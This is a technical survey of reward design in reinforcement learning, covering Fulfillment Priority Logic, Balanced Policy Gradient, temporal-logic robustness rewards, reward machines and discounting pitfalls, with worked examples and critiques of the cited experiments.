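In a 2021 paper, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that a single reward is enough in practice, since it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. Teoh and colleagues also disagree, arguing that an agent trained on only one reward has no basis for adapting when its users' priorities change. This objection holds even if every goal has a perfect scalar reward, because it concerns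 what the agent can do when the goal is replaced.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights the first and third conditions, which exclude goals that people can't compare or won't trade off at all. For example, a designer who ranks safety strictly above speed won't give up any safety for more speed. A large enough penalty for unsafe behavior may come close to that ranking in practice.

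The reward hypothesis also gives little support to the weighted sums in Hopper and LunarLander. It holds that a suitable reward exists under certain conditions, not that adding the available terms with fixed weights will produce it. The lower of the two totals is also a single number, and maximizing it selects the bounding hopper, which no choice of weights could select. Other rules fall between the sum and the minimum, such as the power means that Fulfillment Priority Logic uses to combine objectives.

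## Fulfillment Priority Logic: replacing addition with graded logical operators

Fulfillment Priority Logic (FPL) lets a designer write that a hopper should be fast AND economical, without specifying how much extra torque is acceptable for each extra metre per second. El Mabsout and colleagues developed FPL and Balanced Policy Gradient (BPG), a learning algorithm that trains a policy directly on such formulas. They rewrote the rewards of Pendulum, Reacher, Hopper and LunarLander in FPL, then compared BPG with standard algorithms on the original scores.

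### Averages that penalise neglect

Every objective first needs a *fulfillment*, a score from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. FPL combines these scores with a *power mean*:

μₚ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The designer chooses the exponent p of the power mean. With p = 1, it is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and a very negative p gives almost exactly the lowest score.

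| Mean | p | (1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.316 | 0.548 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.182 | 0.545 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.100 | 0.500 |

The arithmetic mean gives a policy that excels at one objective and neglects the other the same score as one that does moderately well at both. The other means give the balanced policy a clearly higher score. They also rank the bounding hopper first in the speed-and-height example. Its scores divided by ten are (0.4, 0.4), for which every mean with p ≤ 0 equals 0.4. For the specialists' (1, 0), those means equal zero.

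The trade-off between objectives is no longer constant. A small improvement in x₂ raises the combined score (x₁/x₂)^(1−p) times as much as the same improvement in x₁. When x₂ is neglected, as at (1, 0.1), this ratio is 10 under the geometric mean and 100 under the harmonic mean. At (0.6, 0.5), the ratios are only 1.2 and 1.44.

The geometric mean also partly solves the problem of units. Halving every speed score multiplies each policy's result by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But where a score reaches zero matters a great deal. If full torque scores 0 for economy, a policy that always uses it gets zero overall, however fast it moves. If full torque scores 0.5, the same policy can get up to 0.71.

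### AND, OR, NOT and priority

FPL has four operators:

| Operator | Formula |
|---|---|
| x AND y | μₚ(x, y), with p ≤ 0 |
| NOT x | 1 − x |
| x OR y | 1 − μₚ(1 − x, 1 − y), with p ≤ 0 |
| Priority offset [x]_δ | (x + max(δ, 0)) / (1 + δ) |

OR follows from the other two, since "x or y" means "not (neither x nor y)". For (1, 0.1) it gives 1, because one complete success is enough. A positive offset δ raises an objective's score before it is combined with the others, so failing at that objective lowers the combined score less.

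When scores are 0 or 1, FPL's AND, OR and NOT behave like ordinary logic. Between those values they differ from fuzzy logic, an older system of graded truth that often uses the product for AND. The product of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.25, while FPL's AND gives 0.5, which makes sense if both objectives are half fulfilled.

The drawback is that the result depends on where the brackets go. Take scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 with p = 0. A single AND over all three gives 0.46. Combining the two perfect scores first gives 0.32, and combining 1 with 0.1 first gives 0.56. An objective inside a nested pair has a quarter of the total weight, while one outside it has half, so moving a bracket changes the weights.

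El Mabsout and colleagues argue that a plain average behaves like OR when objectives compete. Their toy model has two efforts, b₀ and b₁, each between 0 and 1, which interfere with each other:

f₀ = b₀(1 − αb₁), f₁ = b₁(1 − αb₀)

With α = 1, full effort on one objective gives (1, 0), and the best equal split gives (0.25, 0.25). The first scores higher under the average and OR, while the split scores higher under AND. The result for the average depends on how strongly the objectives compete. Full effort on both gives 1 − α each, which beats (1, 0) on average whenever α is below 0.5, so maximizing the average also favors pursuing both objectives when competition is weak.

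### Why the operators act on long-run values

FPL applies its operators to predictions of long-run success rather than to the reward at each step. For each objective, the critic (a neural network that predicts returns) estimates Q, the discounted sum of future scores. No score exceeds 1, so Q cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying Q by 1 − γ scales it to between 0 and 1. El Mabsout and colleagues call the result an FQ-value. An objective that scores 0.6 at every step forever has an FQ-value of 0.6.

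Suppose a robot alternates between pushing, which scores 0.2 for speed and 0 for economy, and gliding, which scores 1 for both. A steadier robot scores 0.52 for both at every step. Leaving out discounting, the geometric AND rates them as follows:

| Behaviour | AND at each step, then average | Average first, then AND |
|---|---|---|
| Push and glide | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Steady | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Applying AND at every step penalises the push as a total failure, even though the push makes the glide possible. A pendulum's swing-up has the same structure, with effort first and rest afterwards.

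*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds this step-by-step option to the two from the coin-toss example, judging each episode and judging the average over many. All three are sure to have the same best policy only for a weighted sum. In the paper's example, three workers share three toxic jobs. If the most skilled worker always takes the worst job, that worker's daily dose is 17.5, below a danger level of about 25, but the monthly total is 525, above a monthly level of about 400. Swapping with the next most skilled worker would lower that total but expose the colleague to 28 in a day, above the daily level. No single choice of timescale respects both limits.

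Some objectives should be evaluated at each step. Mertens and colleagues point out that many light bumps don't add up to one car crash. The fusion controller in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* also applies its smoothed minimum at every step. It turns each error d into a score of 1 / (1 + (d/c)²), where c is the error that scores one half, and then averages the scores with weights proportional to e^(−5 × score), so that low scores dominate.

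Unlike a power mean, this average can fall when one of its scores rises. If one score is 0.1 and the other rises from 0.5 to 1, the average drops from 0.148 to 0.110, because the higher score loses nearly all its weight. Raising any score that is already more than 0.2 above the average lowers the reward. The fusion reward also still uses addition. It gives the controller an extra point per step once the plasma has moved from resting against the wall to a shape held by magnetic fields. The controller departs from its shape targets around this transition in order to achieve it.

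### Balanced Policy Gradient, step by step

Standard algorithms assume that rewards add up over time, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that a non-linear rule breaks this assumption. BPG avoids part of the problem by predicting each objective separately, since each one still adds up, and by applying the logic only when updating the policy. It extends DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to act and another to predict the return.

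1. BPG adds noise to the parameters of the policy network, runs an episode and stores the states, actions and separate scores.
2. After the episode, it calculates the discounted fulfillment that actually followed each step.
3. It draws stored steps at random and moves the critic's prediction for each objective towards (1 − γ)r + γ · FQ(next state), where r is the score just received. Slowly updated copies of the two networks supply the value of the next state.
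4. It also pulls the predictions towards the fulfillment calculated after the episode, with a strength α that the designer sets.
5. For each sampled state, the FPL formula combines the critic's predictions into one number. BPG adjusts the policy to raise the root mean square of these numbers, and then repeats the process.

The root mean square gives the least weight to the states that are going worst. A state with a combined score of 0.9 influences the policy nine times as strongly as one with a score of 0.1. This is the reverse of how AND works within a state, where the neglected objective gets the most weight. El Mabsout and colleagues give no reason for choosing the root mean square.

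The extra pull towards observed results counteracts overestimation, a common fault of learned predictions. Overestimation does more harm with AND than with a sum. Suppose one action has true values of (0.8, 0.05) and another has (0.25, 0.25). The second has the higher geometric mean, 0.25 to 0.20. If the critic overestimates all four values by 0.1, the first action wrongly scores higher, 0.37 to 0.35. A weighted sum would rank the two actions the same way with or without this error.

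*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) also identifies this sensitivity, along with a second problem that accurate predictions don't solve. In the paper's example, one action has two equally likely outcomes, each with a utility of 9, but the average of the two outcomes has a utility of only 5. A learner that stores averages therefore prefers another action with a utility of 7. In the paper's tests, all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended with the wrong action. With AND, averaging causes the opposite error, as in the coin toss between running and jumping, where the average looks good although every episode neglects one objective.

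El Mabsout and colleagues tested their correction on Hopper, after deliberately making the target networks less stable. The average prediction error after 38,000 steps was 0.627 on the scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.146 with α = 0.75 and to 0.138 with α = 2.

The formula for observed results extends the last score forever after a truncation and adds nothing after a termination. This suits Hopper, where termination means a fall, but in LunarLander a successful landing also terminates the episode. With γ = 0.99, a craft that scores 1 for landing only on its last step has an observed landing value of 0.01, and its score for being near the pad stops accumulating too. Taken literally, the formula favours hovering above the pad over landing on it. The update in the third step, as printed, makes no exception for termination, so the two corrections move the critic towards different values there.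 BPG's landers did reach 200 points, which they could hardly have done without landing, so the code presumably handles this case differently.

BPG's policy depends only on the current state, and the FPL formula scores only what happens from that state onward, so a lander that has already wasted most of its fuel gets the same score as one that has wasted none. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example of how such a policy can fail. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the policy then chooses which of the two to add. If only the lower of the two totals counts, a policy that takes the first reward into account always gets 4, while one that doesn't averages 2 because it chooses wrongly half the time.

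However, a policy that depends on past rewards needs them to be measured even after training, which may require sensors that a deployed robot doesn't have. BPG avoids this requirement, and in steady hopping it probably loses little by ignoring past rewards, because the future looks much like the past.

### The four rewards, rewritten

| Task | Original reward | FPL version |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −θ² − 0.1θ̇² − 0.001τ² | angle² AND low torque |
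| Reacher | −d − 0.1‖a‖² | distance² AND (low torque at every joint) |
| Hopper | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | (forward speed of every limb) AND (low torque at every joint) |
| LunarLander | Progress, leg contact, fuel and final outcome | near AND [very near]₀.₁ AND [legs]₀.₁ AND [landed]₀.₁ AND [fuel]₀.₅ |

(For Reacher, El Mabsout and colleagues give the disputed torque weight as 0.1.)

The logical versions are easier to read, but they change the original rewards. Pendulum loses its speed penalty, LunarLander its speed and tilt terms, and Hopper its survival bonus. Hopper's new reward also requires every limb to move forward, while the original measures only the torso.

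Effort also matters far more in the FPL version of Hopper, where low torque is half of the formula, than in the original, which barely penalizes it. How strongly this restrains the robot depends on how torque is converted to a score between 0 and 1, and El Mabsout and colleagues don't print those conversions for any of the four tasks. They do warn that a badly chosen conversion will distort the priorities.

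The squares are weights in another form. With p = 0, Pendulum's formula is

√(angle² × low torque) = angle × √(low torque)

so a 1% improvement in the angle score is worth as much as a 2% improvement in the torque score. In Reacher the brackets double this effect, and 1% on distance is worth about 4% on the torque score of either joint. The square has to enter as part of a score, because the logic has no operator for it and repeating an objective changes nothing: angle AND angle is just angle.

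### What LunarLander's offsets do

With an offset of 0.5, a lander that fails completely on fuel scores (0 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.33 instead of 0. With an offset of 0.1, it scores 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.09. A perfect score stays at 1 in both cases. The next table gives the overall result if the lander fails completely at one objective and is perfect at the other four.

| Failed objective | Overall, p = 0 | Overall, p = −1 |
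|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Landed (or legs, or very near) | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Near | 0 | 0 |

Without its offset, fuel would have a veto. A perfect landing that scored 0 for fuel would be worth no more than a crash.

The offsets are meant to produce a natural curriculum in which the lander first approaches the pad, then lands, then saves fuel. The formula's slopes support a milder version of this. With p = 0, the benefit of a small improvement in an objective is proportional to 1 / (x + δ).

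| Objective | Benefit early on (near = 0.05, others = 0) | Benefit when all scores are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 20 | 1 |
| Very near, legs, landed | 10 | 0.91 |
| Fuel | 2 | 0.67 |

Early on, getting nearer to the pad is worth ten times as much as saving fuel, but by the end it is worth only 1.5 times as much. The priorities shift gradually, and fuel matters from the beginning. Once the "near" score passes 0.1, improving the three middle objectives is worth more than improving "near" if those three are still at zero.

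Negative offsets, which the definition also allows, don't work as written. With δ = −0.5, the formula becomes x / 0.5, so a perfect score gives 2, which is outside the permitted range, and NOT turns that into −1. With δ = −1, the formula divides by zero. El Mabsout and colleagues intend lower offsets to mean higher priority, but with p = 0, a negative offset multiplies the objective by a constant, which doesn't change how a simple AND ranks policies. With p = −1, it lowers the objective's priority. None of the four formulas uses a negative offset, so the error doesn't affect the experiments.

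### The minimum-fulfillment guarantee

If the combined score is high, no single objective can be very low. The worst case for a given output y is that every objective except one is perfect. Solving the power mean for the remaining score gives the lowest value it can have:

minimum = (n(yᵖ − 1) + 1)^(1/p)

For two objectives, p = −2 and an output of 0.9, El Mabsout and colleagues print a guaranteed minimum of 0.38. The formula gives

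(2 × (0.9⁻² − 1) + 1)^(−1/2) = 1.469^(−1/2) ≈ 0.825

The printed figure is correct for an output of 0.5. The error appears in both the conference version and El Mabsout and colleagues' latest revision, from November 2025. The printed figure understates the guarantee, so it would not have given anyone false reassurance.

The correct numbers reveal something else about when the choice of mean matters.

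| Mean of two objectives | Guaranteed minimum at output 0.9 | At output 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.800 | 0 |
| Geometric | 0.810 | 0.250 |
| Harmonic | 0.818 | 0.333 |
| p = −2 | 0.825 | 0.378 |

(The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric row uses its limit, yⁿ.)

At an output of 0.9, a plain average guarantees almost as much as the stricter means. The logic makes a difference at moderate outputs, where the trained policies are. BPG's hoppers averaged 0.625 on their own formula. With p = 0, that output guarantees group scores of at least 0.39 for both speed and torque, but a single joint's torque score could still be as low as 0.06. When BPG applies the formula to the critic's predictions, the guarantee is only as reliable as those predictions. It also doesn't ensure that training will reach any particular output.

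### Faster learning on the original scores

El Mabsout and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times per task and counted the steps it needed to reach a threshold on the original reward. CrossQ was the fastest of the existing methods.

| Task | Threshold | BPG | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (continuous) | 200 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopper | 2,000 | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

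BPG needed 44% fewer steps than CrossQ on LunarLander and 59% fewer on Hopper. The reported improvement on Pendulum was 51%, and BPG also came first on Reacher. The abstract's figure of up to 500% better sample efficiency is relative to SAC, a weaker competitor.

Scoring every algorithm on the original reward is a demanding test for BPG, which trained on a different objective. But the threshold for Hopper is only slightly more than half of Gymnasium's own threshold, and a hopper reaches it by staying upright for the whole episode and averaging 1 metre per second.

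In the conference version, El Mabsout and colleagues add that FPL helps more in tasks with more complex objectives. The comparison with CrossQ doesn't support this, since the saving was smaller on LunarLander, which has five objectives, than on Pendulum, which has two.

The most direct test of the logic is an ablation on Hopper that compares BPG with and without FPL, using ten runs of 48,000 steps for each.

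| | With FPL | Without FPL |
|---|---|---|
| FPL score | 0.625 | 0.194 |
| Original reward | 2,289 | 750 |

Without FPL, many hoppers stood still and collected about 1,000 points. The FPL formula gives standing still a score of only 0.000038, so hoppers trained with it could not settle there. El Mabsout and colleagues call standing still reward hacking, but the comparison of returns suggests that these hoppers were stuck in their learning and that FPL helped hoppers start moving. The test also stopped early, at 48,000 steps. DDPG takes 154,400 steps to reach 2,000 points, so some of the hoppers that stood still might have started hopping later.

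### Where the gains might come from

BPG differs from CrossQ in its measurements, reward scaling, rule for combining rewards, extra training signal for the critic, and exploration noise. Any of these could make learning faster. The limb speeds are a strong candidate on Hopper because, unlike the original reward, they show which part of the body isn't moving forward. A weighted sum of limb speeds might have got the hopper moving too.

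The ablation keeps the same learning algorithm, but El Mabsout and colleagues don't specify whether the version without FPL averaged the same limb and torque scores or used the original reward. The comparison isolates the effect of the logic only if that version averaged the same scores. A cleaner experiment would train BPG on identical scores with p = 1 and with p = 0, and would also train CrossQ on an ordinary sum of the new measurements.

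FPL, too, requires tuning by hand. LunarLander's original reward has eight weights. The FPL version has four offsets, a value for p and five conversions to a score between 0 and 1, two of which measure distance from the pad on different scales. El Mabsout and colleagues report that behaviour is robust to reasonable changes in p and the offsets, which mainly affect the speed of learning. They chose p = 0 or −1, and report that Pendulum would still balance without the square on its angle score, but would train more slowly. They give no measurements for these variations. Such robustness would be an advantage if confirmed, although Pendulum's original torque weight also tolerates large changes.

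The paper reports that BPG reaches a lower final performance than its competitors and lists this as a limitation of the algorithm. The formula may contribute, because a speed score capped at 1 eventually gives the hopper no reason to go faster, and the heavier emphasis on torque could slow it further. In that case, part of the gap would be a difference in goals, and a designer who wants a hopper that uses little torque might prefer the lower-scoring policy.

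## Temporal logic and reward machines: rewards computed from a formal specification

Fulfillment Priority Logic combines long-run averages, so a designer can't use it to require that a robot visit one place before another, or that it never break a speed limit. Temporal logic, which engineers have long used to specify how software and hardware should behave over time, can express both requirements. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a formula about a whole episode, and a program turns the formula into a reward.

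### Always, eventually and until

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a slice of bread to a toaster and drop it in. Three temporal operators are enough to express most requirements a designer might have.

| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always A | A holds at every step | always slower than 2 m/s |
| eventually A | A holds at one step or more | eventually over the slot |
| A until B | B holds at some step, and A holds at every step before it | gripper closed until over the slot |

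Designers join conditions with AND, OR and NOT. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula "eventually at the target AND always clear of obstacles" for a warehouse robot. The formula specifies the task without bonuses or penalties.

The operators also nest. "Eventually always at the target" requires the arm to arrive and then stay. In a finite episode, this is true if and only if the arm is at the target at the last step, because "always from here on" includes the last step wherever it starts, and includes only that step if it starts there.

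### From a formula to a number

A formula that is only true or false gives a learner little information, because an arm that narrowly misses its goal scores the same as one that never moved. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) therefore uses a *robustness value*, a number whose sign is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and whose size is the margin by which it does so.

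Their language, Truncated Linear Temporal Logic (TLTL), doesn't need time windows for its operators, whereas the established alternative, Signal Temporal Logic, needs one for every operator. With TLTL, a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge doesn't have to guess how long it will take to open the door.

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| f < c | c − f |
| NOT A | minus the value of A |
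| A AND B | the smaller of the two values |
| A OR B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A over the episode |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over the episode |
| A until B | at each step, the smaller of B's value and A's lowest value so far; then the largest of these |

For the formula "eventually within 0.05 m of the target AND always below 2 m/s", an arm that gets as close as 0.03 m and reaches a top speed of 1.5 m/s has a distance margin of 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02 and a speed margin of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. AND takes the smaller margin, so the robustness value is 0.02.

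If the designer measures distance in centimetres instead, the distance margin becomes 2, and the speed margin of 0.5 determines the score. This can change which of two trajectories scores higher.

| Closest distance | Top speed | Value with distance in metres | Value with distance in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 m | 1.9 m/s | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 m | 2.1 m/s | −0.1 | −0.1 |

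The second arm scores higher than the first in metres because it gets closer, but lower in centimetres because it moves faster. The units therefore still act as weights, but they never change the sign of the score, which separates success from failure. The third arm fails in either unit because it breaks the speed limit. A weighted sum has no such dividing line.

### Learning from robustness values

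Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with three joints. In the first task, the arm had to reach a target and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the second, it had to visit three targets in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, and avoid three obstacles.

They compared robustness with two hand-written rewards. One gave 5 points at the target, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere, with further rules for the order of the targets in the second task. The other was a weighted sum of distances. For the first task it was

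r = −c₁ · (distance to target) + c₂ · (sum of distances to the obstacles)

The weights came from a grid search. The formula is a fairly weak baseline because it rewards distance from an obstacle even when the arm is already far from it. If c₂ is more than half of c₁, an arm far from everything gains reward by moving further away.

Over four training runs each, Li and colleagues found that robustness gave the fastest learning and the best final result in both tasks. The tuned weighted sum did nearly as well in the first task but much worse in the second, where the arm learned nothing useful from the points-only reward. However, they scored every trajectory by its robustness value, which only one learner had trained to maximise. The share of trajectories that satisfied the formula would have been a fairer measure.

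The toaster experiment doesn't have this problem, because a slice of bread either ends up in the slot or doesn't. A real Baxter robot trained for 800 episodes of about six seconds each, or about 80 minutes of movement. The formula required the robot to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, keep the gripper closed until then, and keep it open afterwards. The policy trained on this formula succeeded in all ten trials, while the policy trained on a weighted sum never learned when to open the gripper.

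That weighted sum had three hand-tuned weights because a full search on a physical robot would have taken too long. The formula also needed tuning, because the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, a very different scale from the arm's position. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's margins by hand, and they acknowledge that without such rescaling, the learner may optimize only one part of the task.

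### When the minimum hides everything else

In the speed-and-distance example, an arm that slows from 1.5 to 1 m/s does not raise its robustness value, because the distance margin is still the smaller of the two. Taking the minimum also means that one measurement at one of the episode's 200 steps determines the robustness value.

Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because it directs the learner to whatever currently limits its progress. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, treat it as a defect called *shadowing* and list several replacements for the minimum. The table shows how two of these replacements change when the larger of two margins improves.

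| Rule for AND | Margins 0.02 and 0.5 | Margins 0.02 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Log-sum-exp, −(1/β) · ln(Σ e^(−β · margin)), with β = 10 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean, √((1 + 0.02)(1 + larger margin)) − 1 | 0.237 | 0.392 |

Log-sum-exp is smooth, which suits gradient-based learning, but it barely reduces the shadowing. The arithmetic-geometric mean rewards the improvement but is discontinuous, because it uses a different formula when any margin is zero or negative. If one margin is 0.5 and the other rises from zero to slightly above zero, the result jumps from 0 to 0.22.

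Singh and Saha propose a smooth rule that avoids shadowing. They report that it consistently outperformed the existing replacements on several Gym control tasks, but a positive value no longer guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula. They argue that a training reward doesn't need this guarantee, and they still use the ordinary minimum to check whether the trained controllers are safe. Using separate measures for training and checking is sensible, and it follows the advice of Booth and colleagues to define the reward twice.

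### Reward machines

A robustness value for the whole trajectory is available only when the episode ends. A *reward machine* can give rewards during the episode. It is a finite automaton, which has a finite set of stages and moves between them in response to events in the environment. Each move can carry a reward.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations.

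| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Reaches the coffee | Deliver | 0 |
| Fetch | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Deliver | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Deliver | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine where it is and pays nothing.

Suppose the robot is in the corridor halfway between the coffee and the office. Without coffee it should turn one way, and with coffee the other. If the observation contains only the robot's position, these two situations look identical, so no policy based on position alone can do the task reliably. Nor can a reward based on position alone describe it, because arriving at the office should earn a point only on the second leg. The learner therefore receives the machine's current stage as an extra input. (If the observation already indicated whether the robot was holding coffee, it wouldn't need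 one.)

The machine also lets the learner get more from its experience. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee and earns nothing. The program has the machine's rules, so it can store a second copy of that step as if the robot had been in the Deliver stage, with a reward of 1. The learner can then discover how to deliver coffee before it has ever found any. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM).

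A machine with finitely many stages can count only up to a fixed number. The LunarLander variant in which the craft must stand on the pad for 50 steps before taking off again would need about 50 stages. Someone also has to write the code that detects each event. "Reaches the coffee" means entering a particular square in a grid, but in continuous control it means coming within some distance of the coffee, which the designer has to choose.

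### Quantitative monitors and Pendulum's new numbers

The coffee reward machine gives a single point at the end, which is hard to learn from. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) combines an automaton with graded scores. Each basic statement, such as "upright", gets a score from 0 to 1. The resulting monitor keeps running minimums and maximums of these scores and gives a reward at every step.

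Their Pendulum specification has three clauses, each with a hand-set weight:

- eventually upright: 25
- eventually always (upright AND stabilised): 10
- true: −1, a charge for each step

The upright score is u = (1 + cos θ) / 2, and the stabilised score is s = 1 − |θ̇| / 8. "Eventually" becomes the highest score so far, and "eventually always" becomes the current score. The monitor adds up the weighted clauses, so the reward for each step is

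r = 25 · (highest u so far) + 10 · min(u, s) − 1

This is another weighted sum, though its terms differ from the original penalties on angle, speed and torque.

| Behaviour | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hang still, having never swung | −1 |
| Hang still, having been upright once | 24 |
| Balance upright | 34 |

Pendulum episodes all have the same length, so the −1 can't affect which policy is best, and only the ratio of 25 to 10 matters. With that ratio, a rod that swings through the top once and then hangs still receives 71% as much reward per step as one that balances. But the running maximum removes a difficulty in the original reward, because a rod that falls back to build up speed is still rewarded for the height it has already reached.

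Because of the running maximum, a hanging rod earns −1 or 24 depending on its past. Adalat and Belardinelli define the learner's state to include the monitor's current stage but not the stored maximum, so the learner can't distinguish these two cases unless their code also supplies the maximum.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared rewards by scoring the end of every training episode from 0 to 100% and averaging over ten runs. The table includes two more control tasks, Acrobot (swing a two-link arm above a line) and Mountain Car (rock an underpowered car up a hill). The Boolean monitor uses true-or-false statements instead of graded scores.

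| Task | Original reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| LunarLander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one on all six control tasks in the study, but beat the original reward only on Mountain Car.

The comparison with the Boolean monitor on Pendulum was hardly fair. The monitor counts the rod as upright only if cos θ equals exactly 1, which almost never happens in a simulation, so the learner received −1 at nearly every step whatever it did. The Pendulum score is the average of u and s, so a rod that hangs motionless scores 50%, more than the learner scored with the Boolean monitor.

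The LunarLander specification has a more familiar flaw, in that it rewards hovering more than landing. Its two main clauses each give up to 50 points per step, one for being close to the pad and one for the best "soft landing" so far. The soft-landing score depends on closeness, tilt and rotation but doesn't require touching the ground. A craft that hovers level just above the pad therefore earns about 98 points per step, while landing would end the episode and the reward. A badly chosen survival bonus has the same flaw, and writing the reward in temporal logic didn't prevent it. The flaw probably didn't cause the low score, because a hovering craft would have scored about 80%. The learners seem to have rarely managed to hover above the pad.

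### Writing the arithmetic into the formula

In most of this work, the formula contains names such as "upright", and separate code defines them. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, let the designer write the definitions inside the formula. Their logic is *first-order*, which here means that a basic statement can be an equation or inequality about measured quantities. For a version of Reacher, one formula reads

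eventually (x ≤ −0.19 AND next eventually (x − 0.1)² + (y − 0.1)² < 0.01²)

The arm must first stretch far to the left and then bring its fingertip within 1 cm of a target. A general-purpose solver checks which inequalities hold at each step, and other software converts the formula into an automaton. The designer can define a new task by writing a new line of text, without writing new code. The statements can also mix data types, so a warehouse robot's formula might require a position, a weight below 10 and the box label "H123".

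Olivieri and colleagues left out operators that compare a quantity with its own next value, to keep the logic manageable. A designer who wants to limit how much the torque changes between steps would therefore have to add the previous torque to the state.

The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so the policy learns nothing from most early episodes. *Hindsight experience replay* reduces this problem. The policy receives the goal as an input, and after a failed episode the program stores a copy with the goal replaced by the state the robot reached. If a car aims for one parking space and stops in another, the copy is a successful example of reaching the second space. This works because the goal consists of numbers that the program can swap.

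Olivieri and colleagues combined hindsight replay with the counterfactual method for reward machines. Their program copies each trajectory once for each of the automaton's n stages, then relabels the goals as well, which gives 2n artificial trajectories. They tested the combination on four car-parking tasks, with 20 training runs per method.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint, then a target position | Counterfactual copies alone matched the best methods |
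| Two checkpoints in any order, then a target position | Counterfactual copies alone matched the best methods |
| One checkpoint, then park at the right angle | Methods with hindsight replay did best |
| Two checkpoints in any order, then park at the right angle | Only the combination learned the task |

The combination learned faster on two of three Reacher tasks, but no method was best throughout. Every method in these experiments used the same all-or-nothing reward. The results therefore support the combination as a way to learn from sparse rewards, but they don't show that a formula works better than a tuned weighted sum.

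There is even a weighted sum inside the formula. The car counts as parked if

|x − a| + 0.2 · |y − b| + 0.02 · |α − c| + 0.02 · |β − d| < 0.0144

where α and β are the sine and cosine of its heading, and a to d describe the parking space. With these weights, a car in exactly the right position can be 33 degrees askew and still count as correctly parked. A designer who cares about the angle could write it as a separate condition, such as "within 5 degrees", and then wouldn't need an exchange rate between angle and position.

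### Discounting and unfinished tasks

The formula "eventually at the goal" sets no deadline, while a discounted reward favours arriving early. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which a robot has two options. The first has a 50% chance of reaching the goal at once and otherwise leads to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the robot has a small chance of reaching the goal at each step, so it is certain to get there eventually.

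The formula favours waiting, but if the robot earns 1 point per step at the goal and γ is 0.99, the gamble has a higher return whenever the average wait is longer than about 100 steps. Jothimurugan and colleagues also present a 2021 theorem that for some formulas about endless tasks, no discounted reward yields the correct optimal policy in every environment. Tasks with a fixed number of steps avoid this problem. A single point at the last step, given only if the formula holds, ranks policies exactly by how often they succeed, but this reward is about as sparse as possible.

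Adding rewards for partial progress brings the conflict back. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) starts with a reward function generated from the automaton, which gives reward for each stage that brings the learner closer to completion. In the paper's example, a robot has 25 steps to collect two flags, and γ is 0.9. It can collect the near flag at step 10 and then run out of time, or collect the far flag at step 16 and the near one at step 20.

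| Plan | Return with 1 point per flag |
|---|---|
| Near flag only | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 |
| Both flags | 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34 |

The unfinished plan scores higher than the complete one. The proposed remedy is to check the success rate regularly during training and, if it is too low, raise the reward for stages the policy hasn't reached. In the example, one update raises the second flag's reward from 1 to 101, and the complete plan then scores 13.85. Raising the reward to 1.35 would have been enough, as would keeping the original rewards and using a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the complete plan 1.69 and the unfinished one 0.91.

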